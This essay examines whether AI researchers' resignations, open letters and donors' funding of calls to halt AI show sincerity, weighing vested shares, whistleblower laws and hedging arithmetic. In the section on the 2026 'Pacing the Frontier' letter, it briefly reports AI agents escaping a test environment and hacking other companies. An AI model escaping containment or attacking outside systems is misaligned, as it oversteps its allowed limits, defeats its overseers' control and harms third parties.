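Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team until he resigned on February 9, 2026. In a letter posted on X, he wrote that "the world is in peril" because of a set of connected crises, including AI. He also wrote that people at the company constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most, but, as El Observador points out, he gave no concrete examples. He did not ask for a law, a pause or any particular change at Anthropic. He said he planned to move back to Britain, write, and perhaps study poetry.

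Sharma was the lead author of an Anthropic paper on flattery by chatbots in October 2023, more than two years before he left, so he had very probably passed the six-month mark at which shares begin to vest and kept a good part of his grant. He gave up the rest, along with a team leader's salary, four months before the company filed for a stock market listing.

Sharma left his job for poetry rather than for a rival, which someone after money would be unlikely to do. As far as money goes, his departure is better evidence of sincerity than Leike's. But his letter was so general that his sincerity supports no particular claim about AI, and it contains no forecast whose accuracy could be judged.

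### Four months at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon's resignation attracted far more attention than any of these. He studied mathematics at Cambridge and tried commodity trading before joining OpenAI in 2023 through a six-month programme for people new to AI research. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text and other data. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a friend urged him to leave that work because it could be dangerous for the world, but he stayed.

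In 2026 Jacob Coxon moved to Anthropic, which he thought was more cautious. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reports that he switched from pretraining to safety research a week before he resigned, and that the switch did not relieve his "feeling of impending doom".

Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, so he left with none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026), whose article appeared in *Scoop* the day after he resigned. Mills contrasted him with researchers who had resigned over safety after years of work, "presumably after their stock vested".

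The two missing months mattered because companies differ in how long employees must wait for their shares to vest. OpenAI cut its wait from the usual twelve months to six in April 2025, and that December it told staff it was dropping the wait altogether, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI scraps six-month equity vesting requirement for employees* (2025). A researcher who left OpenAI after four months under the new rule would probably have kept a few months' worth of shares.

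Nobody has published the size of Coxon's grant. If it followed the common four-year schedule, an eighth of it would have vested at six months, so waiting two more months would have secured him $125,000 of every $1 million. He would have had to stay the full four years to earn all of the remaining $875,000.

He knew that the shares might soon be easy to sell. The day after his post, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Anthropic aimed to list as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Anthropic listed on November 19 at $83 a share, less than two weeks after his first shares would have vested. The shares opened at $111.50, dipped below $83 on November 24 and closed at $91.88 on November 27, according to Infobae. In an interview with him that day, the news agency AFP noted that most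 of his former colleagues had just become multimillionaires. The French site Boursorama carried the interview as *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026).

Coxon said that the financial cost barely counted in his decision. He may have sincerely thought the stakes were enormous, or he may already have owned enough OpenAI stock not to need the Anthropic shares.

News reports disagree on some of the details:

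- **What he left behind.** In an English version of the AFP interview, The Standard wrote that he resigned before his shares "fully vested", which would allow for some having vested. Boursorama wrote that he left before acquiring his Anthropic shares, which agrees with what he told Mills.
- **What kind of shares.** The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* calls them stock options, meaning rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Mills calls them equity. Options would be worth less, since the holder has to pay for the shares.
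- **How long he worked at OpenAI.** His own post gives three years of pretraining research across both companies. The Standard gives three years at OpenAI and then a few months at Anthropic.

The last point affects only how much OpenAI stock he had earned. None of the reports contradicts the main fact, that he left Anthropic early with nothing vested, but they all rely on his own account.

### What Coxon accused the companies of

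His post said that neither company was "acting responsibly". He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. People at Anthropic, he wrote, understood the stakes well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first.

The next day he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about the future, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing its models. He also regarded Anthropic's efforts as genuine, according to The Standard's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). These statements are consistent if he objected to the race itself, which he considered reckless however carefully each company ran it. But his testimony can show only what his colleagues believed and how competition felt from the inside, since he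 did not claim to have witnessed misconduct at Anthropic. He rejects the label "whistleblower" for this reason, saying he only repeated in public what AI researchers discuss in private.

In the same thread he called for American companies to agree on the pace of development, and said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces the thread at length in Turkish. By November he had gone further, telling AFP that Anthropic should refuse to pursue recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human help, and that only political action would slow the companies down.

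Coxon did not have to resign to say these things. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him while still working at Anthropic, and so did Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there and said he was posting in a personal capacity. As far as anyone has reported, both kept their jobs and shares. Coxon lost his Anthropic shares because he resigned, not because he gave the warning, whereas Kokotajlo could have kept his money by promising silence. This makes Coxon's resignation a little harder to interpret, because people also leave jobs they find unbearable, and he had described a feeling of doom that a new role hadn't cured.

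### The shares he kept

On November 9 the Stanford political scientist Rob Reich asked Coxon in public why he still held his OpenAI shares. "I like money, bro," Coxon answered. "I agree, it's blood money." Reich told Coxon he could take the moral high ground. According to NDTV, Coxon conceded that it might be easier to argue for AI safety without the stake, and said he would donate it if he thought it would change anything. When Reich pressed him, Coxon replied that Reich could also stop asking. Coxon said "Yeah" when Reich called that a dodge.

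Coxon also said he was not sure he had been right to leave Anthropic, since he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research. He said he might go back to an AI company. If he does, he will have given up less by resigning than it seemed in September.

The exchange made him look greedy to many people on social media, but a man building a reputation for sacrifice would hardly have admitted that he liked the money. The admission was also slightly against his interest, since it damaged his standing as a witness. It shows that he cared about money as well as AI, which most people would have assumed.

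Whether the stake undermines Coxon's credibility, as Reich asked, depends on how warnings like his affect OpenAI. If restraint would hurt the company, he was still speaking against his interest in September, and selling the shares first would have weakened his position. If the critics are right that such warnings help sell the product, he was helping his own portfolio. His remark that he had nothing left to gain applied only to Anthropic's valuation.

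Within days of Coxon's warning, Altman said that listing OpenAI in 2026 would not be advisable and cited safety worries. According to Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026), Coxon may have caused the delay or only prompted the announcement of one already planned. Nolan had reported before Altman spoke that OpenAI's timetable was slipping towards 2027, which favours the second possibility. A delay means Coxon must wait longer to sell shares on the open market, but investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in a private funding round in November, so he had no obvious loss from his warning.

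A few days after the Stanford event he reversed himself and pledged to give the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations. He had not named any by November 19, when AFP reported that he still held the stake. He can probably carry out the pledge, because OpenAI told staff in November 2025 that current and former employees could donate eligible shares (Field, 2025, *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*).

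If he follows through, he will take a financial loss, possibly a very large one. But his pledge came after public ridicule had made it harder to keep the money, so it is weaker evidence of his motives in September than an unprompted gift would have been. The donation would also give organisations that warn about AI a stake in OpenAI's value, at least until they sold the shares.

### Which departures are strong signals

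Kokotajlo's case is the strongest of the five. He put most of his family's wealth at risk only to keep his freedom to speak, when signing an agreement would have protected the money. Someone who mainly wanted money would very rarely do that, so his choice should be strong evidence that he was sincere.

Coxon's resignation is also good evidence that he was not acting for financial gain, because he could have collected his first shares by waiting two months. The size of his sacrifice is harder to judge, since he has not disclosed his OpenAI stake, and forgoing a million is a much smaller sacrifice for someone who already has several million. Sharma gave up an uncertain but probably large sum to leave the industry, though his warning was too vague to test. Leike's move to a rival and Hinton's retirement need not have involved any sacrifice, but that does not make their warnings less sincere.

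The premise that resigning cost the researchers something does not fully hold for any of the five if it requires a loss that has already happened. If an expected loss or a forgone gain is enough, it holds well for Kokotajlo and fairly well for Coxon.

| Researcher | What was at stake | What he kept | What he did next | What he asked for | Did he accuse his employer? | Strength as evidence against gain |
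|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, Google, 2023 | Forwent a late-career salary | His existing wealth | Retired and spoke publicly | No further scaling until companies know they can control AI | No, he praised Google | Weak, though he had little to gain |
| Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | Risked about $1.7 million in vested shares | Apparently all of those shares | Started a forecasting group | Freedom for staff to raise concerns | Yes, he had lost confidence in its leaders | Strong |
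| Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | Forwent unvested shares, and may have risked vested ones | Probably his vested shares | Similar work at Anthropic | That OpenAI put safety first | Yes, in specific terms | Weak |
| Sharma, Anthropic, 2026 | Forwent salary and unvested shares | Probably his vested shares | Planned to write and perhaps study poetry | Nothing specific | Only in general terms | Moderate |
| Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | Forwent all his Anthropic shares, two months before the first vested | OpenAI shares, which he later pledged to donate | Planned to work for a nonprofit | Agreements on pace, perhaps a temporary ban on more capable models | Yes, of racing, but he had seen no compromise on safety at Anthropic | Fairly strong, less so if his OpenAI stake is large |

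## Open letters from employees of AI companies

Few worried employees resign, but many more sign open letters, which lets them keep their salaries and shares. A signature is therefore weaker evidence than a resignation of how strongly one person feels, though a long list of signatures is better evidence of how many people agree. A signer's risk depends largely on whether the employer likes the request, and three letters, two from 2024 and one from 2026, differ sharply in this respect.

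### A right to warn

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. One of them was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement that spring. Geoffrey Hinton and two other prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. The signers counted human extinction among the possible risks of AI, but they did not ask for a slower pace. They wanted employees to be free to speak, and they asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

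1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate for such criticism by interfering with vested shares or other vested benefits.
2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, so long as they protect trade secrets.
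4. It will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signers argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help because those laws focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" in June 2024. Eight had already left the companies they were warning about. Four of the other five worked at OpenAI and signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. The letter's first principle asked companies not to make or enforce agreements that prohibit criticism over risk-related concerns. OpenAI had partly conceded this in late May, when it released most former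 employees from their non-disparagement agreements.

The request partly served the signers, since two of the principles would protect their jobs and shares. Still, someone who cared only about money would have little use for a right to criticise the company that pays them. The signers' main accusation, that companies know more about the risks than they can be trusted to share, would also hurt those companies if the public believed it. But the accusation is about secrecy, and it adds little support to any forecast of extinction.

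### Support for a bill that OpenAI opposed

Three months later, another group of employees supported a bill in California. SB 1047, which the state's legislature had passed, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write and follow safety plans. It would also have protected employees who spoke up about risks in their companies' models. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports that around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed the bill in a statement on September 9. They wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons.

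Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had urged Governor Gavin Newsom not to sign the bill, so OpenAI employees who supported it were publicly contradicting their employer while the decision was still open. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 signatories and cites a tally by the San Francisco Standard. Thirty-seven of the signatories worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. The 15 at OpenAI were less than 1 percent of its roughly 1,700 employees.

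The other 76 had less at stake. Some were former employees. Others worked at Anthropic, including Chris Olah, one of its founders, and Jan Leike. They were not contradicting their employer, which had told Newsom in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

The employer of the 37 does seem to have stood to lose from the law, since companies seldom lobby against a law that they expect to profit from. But the signers stood to lose very little through their shares. If the law had taken 1 percent off OpenAI's value, an employee with $1 million in shares would have lost $10,000, and only if the letter had changed the governor's mind. The larger risk was that their employer would resent them for signing.

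Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

### Pacing the Frontier

The third letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The letter starts from AI companies' own belief that they could be close to automating AI research. The signers warned that AI might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

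According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 1,134 employees had signed the letter at launch. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, gave the total as 1,324 on August 2, and Scripps News put it at nearly 1,400 in September. akrolsmir (2026), a GitHub user, copied the launch-day list under the title *Pacing the Frontier*. The list had 533 entries from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

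The signers asked for the means to slow down, which is a smaller request than a slowdown itself. Fortune (2026) described it as a request for tools to use "if it ever becomes necessary". The blogger thezvi, who strongly supports the letter, thinks in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this wording explains why so many people could sign. They did not have to agree on whether a slowdown was needed yet or how bad things might get. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed although he did not yet believe the current pace was dangerous. Micah Carroll of OpenAI signed and added that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development.

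Proposals for actual limits soon followed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo started, spent about a week drafting ideas for American rules and published them on August 5 as *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, President Trump rejected the idea, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ κόντρα στην έκκληση των ηγετών της τεχνολογίας*, which draws on The Washington Post. At the end of the month, Trump and the companies adopted an accord that included internal controls and voluntary outside audits but no slowdown.

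| | A Right to Warn, June 2024 | SB 1047 letter, September 2024 | Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Freedom for staff to warn about risks | The governor's signature on a safety bill | US support for tools to pace automated AI development |
| Signatories | 13 | 113 to about 120 | 1,134 at launch, nearly 1,400 by September |
| Employers, current or former | OpenAI 11, Google DeepMind 2 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta | At launch: Anthropic 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191, Meta 62, others 18 |
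| Anonymous | 6 | Some, number unreported | 267 at launch |
| Already left | 8 | Some, number unreported | None, since it was a letter from current staff |
| Employers' position | OpenAI had already dropped some of the terms at issue | OpenAI, Google and Meta against, Anthropic cautiously for | Anthropic and OpenAI for, Google and Meta uncommitted |
| What followed | A California whistleblower law in 2025 | A veto | Policy proposals, then a voluntary accord without a slowdown |

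### When the employer agrees

Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and the company announced its support the day the letter came out. OpenAI agreed in a statement that the world might have to pace AI development (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Meta declined to comment. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*).

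Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language and that pacing was "in everyone's interest". Anthropic and OpenAI had both made the same kind of request before their employees did. Anthropic called in June for the option to slow or pause AI development, and OpenAI followed within days, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

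An employer's endorsement weakens the against-interest argument. The signer no longer risks the employer's anger, so she has not given anything up by signing. It is also doubtful that her employer would lose, since a company is unlikely to endorse a request that it expects to harm it. Suppose that without the company's backing, 20 percent of employees frightened by AI would sign, and 1 percent of those who care only about their pay. A signature is then 20 times as likely from a frightened employee, a likelihood ratio of 20. Once the chief executive has signed, perhaps 40 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second would sign, because signing now looks like loyalty, and the ratio falls to 4. These percentages are invented, but the ratio would fall with any plausible ones.

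William Saunders signed all three letters. He signed the first two as a former employee of OpenAI, criticising the company in one and supporting a bill it opposed in the other. By July 2026, when he signed the third, he worked at Anthropic and was agreeing with his employer. That signature is much weaker evidence of his sincerity, though nothing suggests he had become less sincere. Jacob Coxon also signed in July, as one of hundreds from Anthropic, but observers learned far more about him six weeks later, when he gave up his shares.

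A company's endorsement may still be informative about the company. Its leaders may be frightened too, or they may expect to gain. Townhall's opinion article *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race* (2026) argues that a slowdown would prop up a "duopoly" of OpenAI and Anthropic.

A company could also want a joint slowdown for ordinary commercial reasons, without wanting to shut anyone out. Axios compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would do better by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. For example, two companies might each earn 3 if both race and 4 if both slow down, because they would spend less and have fewer accidents. A company that slowed down alone would earn 1, while its rival would earn 6. Neither would slow down by itself, but each would welcome a rule that binds both. Under those assumptions, an employee argues against her company's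 interest if she asks it to slow down alone, but not if she asks for a binding rule on everyone.

American competition law gives companies another reason to go through the government. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies from the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that an agreement between rivals to slow development could count as an illegal restriction of output under the Sherman Act. Companies would need the government's permission whether they were sincere or self-interested, so asking for its help doesn't reveal which they are.

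Some signers' comments are more revealing than their signatures because they went beyond what their employers had said. Swante Scholz of Google wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "insane and suicidal". Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "conflicted" and said he firmly opposed regulatory capture, which critics suspect the companies of wanting. Only 70 of the 1,134 people on the launch-day list left a public comment, and most of the comments would not have embarrassed an employer.

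### Safety in numbers

A company can easily punish one dissenter but can hardly punish hundreds without damaging itself. If OpenAI had been willing to dismiss five people over a letter, each signer's chance of dismissal would have been one in three with 15 signers and one in 70 with 350. For a signer with $1 million in unvested shares, the expected loss would have fallen from about $333,000 to about $14,000. The real risk in July 2026 was even smaller because OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer had signed.

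The earliest signers of *Pacing the Frontier* may have risked more than the rest, because employees circulated it before its launch, when they could not yet know how many others would sign. But Anthropic and OpenAI had both already called publicly for a way to slow down, so even the first signers at those companies had some protection.

Four OpenAI employees signed *A Right to Warn* anonymously, which protected them from much of the danger of retaliation. Because they risked less, their signatures give outsiders less evidence against the suspicion that advocates are motivated by money. They also gave up any public admiration for signing, so their signatures are fairly good evidence against the suspicion that advocates want status, at least outside the small circle of people who know who signed.

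Many of the 267 anonymous signatures in 2026 came from employees of Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed under his own name, so fear of the employer cannot explain all of them. Some signers may have wanted privacy or worried about a future employer.

Signing an endorsed letter requires almost no sacrifice, so signatures should be a better guide than resignations to how many employees share a view. Andrew Trask compared the list of signatories on launch day with the number of employees on LinkedIn, and thezvi reproduces his figures.

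| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough because LinkedIn totals depend on what people write in their profiles. Google's total also appears to cover only DeepMind, while the signatories include people from other parts of the company, such as Google Cloud. The share of DeepMind's own staff who signed is therefore probably below 1.9 percent.

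The shares of employees who signed are only a minimum for how many agreed with the request, assuming that nobody signed just to please a manager. If 15 percent of Anthropic's staff agreed and two thirds of them signed, the list would be about as long as if 90 percent agreed and one in nine of them signed. Some signers worked outside safety teams, including recruiters, salespeople and Nicholas Joseph, who leads the pretraining of Anthropic's models. Critics have claimed that a movement organised the letter, and an organised campaign would make the list longer without changing anyone's opinion.

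The letter modestly supports the premise that people who made personal sacrifices are typical of advocates. Hundreds of people who had not resigned signed it, expressing a concern that Coxon and Kokotajlo also hold. But they asked for something far milder than a halt, and the list of signatures doesn't show how many would have signed a stronger letter.

### Whistleblower protection

*A Right to Warn* asked AI companies to promise not to retaliate against employees who speak up. Legislators have tried to protect those employees by law. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which included whistleblower protections, but a year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

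SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. Developers of the most powerful models may not punish them for reporting a breach of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. These employees may report to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, much as the second principle of *A Right to Warn* proposed.

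The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would extend protection nationwide. It would cover reports to regulators and members of Congress, and employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay.

Protection of this kind lets the public hear more warnings but gives it less reason to trust each speaker's motives. Imagine 1,000 employees who are sincerely afraid and 1,000 who have some selfish reason to complain, such as a grudge or a wish to make their own dismissal harder. If 2 percent of the first group and 0.2 percent of the second speak up without protection, 20 of the 22 speakers are sincere, or about 91 percent. If protection raises those rates to 8 percent and 4 percent, 80 of the 120 speakers are sincere, or about 67 percent.

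Protecting employees from retaliation makes speaking out weaker evidence of their sincerity, because they risk less. This matters little when others can check what an employee reports. If she gives the attorney general a test result that her company concealed, investigators can examine it, and her motives hardly matter. Protection is most useful for evidence of this kind. Lost evidence of sincerity matters more for a forecast that listeners cannot check, such as a stated chance of extinction, because they often judge it by what the speaker gave up to make it.

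SB 53 already mostly distinguishes reports of specific dangers made through official channels, which it covers, from general warnings to the public, which it does not. It would not help an employee who posted a warning like Coxon's on X.

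## Groups that call for a halt, and donors who own shares in AI companies

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for the means to slow AI development. Several nonprofits go further and ask for a halt. Some of their funding comes from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype and later bought a stake in Anthropic. Defenders of AI safety advocates can cite him as an unusually direct case of a donor who would lose money if the groups he funds succeeded, because his shares would fall. Critics reply that donors like him profit whether or not the groups succeed.

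### What the groups want and who pays for it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, wants governments to agree to halt work worldwide on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its founder, and Nate Soares, its president, argued for this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. PauseAI, a volunteer network that started in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty to stop companies from training the most powerful general-purpose models until researchers know how to control them. ControlAI, based in London, asks legislators to ban superintelligence.

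The Future of Life Institute has raised its demands. In an open letter in March 2023, it asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. A ban with no end date would cost AI companies far more than a six-month pause, because much of their value rests on models that nobody has built yet.

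The institute's largest gift came from cryptocurrency, not AI. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it digital coins that it valued at about $665 million. Earlier gifts were much smaller. Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015, and at about the same time the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave $1 million, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. Tallinn is one of the institute's co-founders, but its reserves are large enough that it can risk offending him.

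MIRI has depended on fewer donors. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, name the investor Peter Thiel as its lead donor around 2010. Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to the founders of DeepMind, and Thiel became its first investor. MIRI's lead donor therefore owned part of an AI company a decade before Anthropic existed.

In 2020 MIRI received a two-year grant of about $7.7 million from Open Philanthropy, which advised Moskovitz and Tuna on their giving and is now called Coefficient Giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Tallinn, promised MIRI up to $1.6 million in matching money for a fundraising drive at the end of 2025. The fund's published grants to all causes rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and Tallinn has said that about half of his giving is not included in them.

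PauseAI is funded by much smaller sums, many of them from individuals who can stop giving if they lose interest. ControlAI is a British company, and small British companies don't have to name donors in the accounts they file, so readers can't tell from its accounts how much of its income comes from people with AI shares.

### What the donors own

Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) reports that the round raised $124 million and valued the company at $623 million. The size of his stake is not public, but Tallinn told the Estonian newspaper's startup site that his percentage of the company had shrunk considerably as Anthropic issued new shares to others in several later rounds.

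By June 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Fortune (2026), about 1,550 times its valuation in the 2021 round. If later rounds diluted an early investor's stake by 70 percent, which is only a guess, each $1 million invested in 2021 would have been worth about $465 million. Äripäev put Tallinn's entire wealth at €474 million in 2024, so Anthropic shares may now make up most of it.

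Moskovitz invested in the same round. Tuna told Forbes India that she and Moskovitz moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, so that any large return would go back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Neither the couple nor their foundation, Good Ventures, owns any of OpenAI, although the foundation gave OpenAI's nonprofit $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, now Meta, which also builds AI, so any Meta shares he still holds give him a personal financial interest in the industry.

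In September 2026 the commentator Kevin Bass, who posts on X as kevinnbass (2026), announced that he had audited Anthropic's finances and called for a congressional investigation. He wrote that the couple's Anthropic stake had risen in value from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion. He also wrote that Good Ventures holds the stake and that it makes up most of the foundation's portfolio.

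The calculation depends on when the stake was worth $500 million. Forbes India gives that figure for mid-November 2025. Anthropic's value rose from $61.5 billion in March of that year to $183 billion in September, so the choice of date can change the result by a factor of three.

| If the stake was worth $500 million when Anthropic was worth | Value in June 2026, at $965 billion | Value in late November 2026, at about $1.3 trillion |
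|---|---|---|
| $61.5 billion (March 2025) | $7.8 billion | $10.6 billion |
| $183 billion (September 2025) | $2.6 billion | $3.6 billion |

All four values are too high because they ignore dilution. Bass's figure of $7.7 billion is close to the value calculated from the earlier date. If Forbes India's date is right, the stake was probably worth about a third as much.

The available tax returns don't show which account is right. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* collects the foundation's returns up to the year that ended in June 2024, when it had $7.94 billion in total assets, and the couple moved the stake some months later. A later return could settle the matter, since American private foundations have to report their investments. An Associated Press report carried by KSL says only that the shares went to an undisclosed nonprofit, so Bass may also be wrong about who holds them.

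His claim that the stake makes up most of the portfolio also looks doubtful. Forbes India put Good Ventures at about $10 billion in late 2025. If that total included the stake at $500 million and everything else kept its value, a stake worth $7.7 billion would be about 45 percent of the portfolio, and one worth $2.6 billion would be a little over a fifth. Either amount is large enough to give whoever runs the nonprofit a strong interest in Anthropic's share price.

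But little of the couple's money visibly pays for calls to halt AI. Kindora's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a profile built from tax filings, lists 50 recent grants of at least $1.49 million each. The recipients include the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of California's Center for Human-Compatible AI and MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, along with groups working on malaria and chicken welfare. The list does not include MIRI, PauseAI, the Future of Life Institute or ControlAI. They could have received smaller grants, since half of the foundation's grants are below $111,000, or money that Coefficient Giving directs from other donors.

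The last big grant to MIRI came in 2020, and the couple invested in Anthropic in 2021. These dates loosely fit a suspicion critics might have, that the couple dropped MIRI to protect their Anthropic shares. But Open Philanthropy published serious doubts about MIRI's research in 2016, when it made its first grant to the group, and those doubts cannot have had anything to do with Anthropic.

So Bass's accusation is mostly about money other than what funds the campaigns for a halt. Tallinn is the shareholder who demonstrably pays for calls to halt AI.

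### Whether paying for a halt is a hedge

A hedge is an investment that gains value when another loses value. An airline can hedge by buying oil contracts, which gain value when fuel becomes expensive. A few illustrative figures show why funding AI's critics isn't a hedge for AI investors, though some people call it one.

Suppose a donor owns $7 billion in AI shares, a halt would halve their value, and the chance of a halt is 10 percent. He gives $2 million to a group that campaigns for a halt, which raises the chance to 11 percent. One percent of $3.5 billion is $35 million, so the gift adds that much to his expected loss on the shares, on top of the $2 million he gave. A real hedge would be a contract that pays him $1.75 billion if a halt happens. With a 10 percent chance of a halt, a fair price would be $175 million.

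| What he holds, in billions of dollars | If there is no halt | If there is a halt | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares only | 7.000 | 3.500 | 6.650 |
| Shares, after making the gift | 6.998 | 3.498 | 6.613 |
| Shares and the contract | 6.825 | 5.075 | 6.650 |

A donor who owns shares in AI companies could protect himself with a contract that costs him some money if the shares do well and compensates him if they fall. A gift to a group calling for a halt leaves him slightly poorer in either case and makes a fall more likely, so nobody would choose it to protect a portfolio.

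One percentage point is a large effect to expect from $2 million, though. If the gift raised the chance of a halt by only a hundredth of a point, his expected loss on the shares would be $350,000, much less than the gift itself. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued similarly that a rich person can vote for higher taxes at almost no cost, because a single vote hardly ever changes what he pays. A donor to a long-shot campaign is in nearly the same position, so defenders exaggerate his sacrifice when they measure it by the billions he owns.

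The figures are also based on the assumption that a halt would lower the value of AI shares. Some lighter rules might help the biggest companies by burdening their rivals, but a halt would stop the biggest companies too.

The harm premise (that the payer would lose if people acted on the warning) is probably true of these donors. But it is almost no evidence about the motives of the people they pay, because these donors are paying for the warning. A researcher at MIRI who demands a halt might reduce Tallinn's wealth, but she would risk her income only by telling him that the danger was small. The argument from the payer's loss therefore works for an employee whose company objects to her warning, but not for the staff of a group whose donors want the halt themselves.

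### Why a shareholder might pay for a halt

Tallinn's gifts are still evidence about his own motives. He has described his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety", and he gives three reasons for it. Well-known AI founders can easily raise money, so they would have built their companies without him. The more money he has, the more he gives away. His giving is needed most if AI progresses fast, which is also when his shares do best.

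The last of these reasons does describe a hedge, but one that protects his cause. Economists who study foundations call it mission hedging. Suppose a donor has $10 million, and ordinary shares would turn it into $20 million whatever AI does. AI shares would turn it into $35 million if AI advances fast and $5 million if it advances slowly. If the two cases are equally likely, both choices yield $20 million on average. But suppose he thinks a dollar spent on safety does three times as much good if AI advances fast. If he counts each dollar in the fast case as three, the ordinary shares are worth $60 million to him in the fast case and $20 million in the slow one, an average of $40 million. The AI shares are worth $105 million and $5 million, an average of $55 million.

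On this reasoning, if governments halted the development he fears, the donor would lose half his fortune when he needed it least. A donor who already plans to give the money away for safety would mind the loss less than an ordinary investor would, which makes his gifts even weaker evidence of sacrifice.

Tallinn has acknowledged problems with the plan. He calls it a fair criticism that someone who fears AI should not invest in it. Buying shares might have sped up the AI development he fears, and he says Anthropic may have found it easier to recruit its first staff because it could point to investors known to worry about AI, though he isn't sure it did. Shares are also hard to sell until a company lists them, so if dangerous AI comes very soon, he won't have turned his into grants in time.

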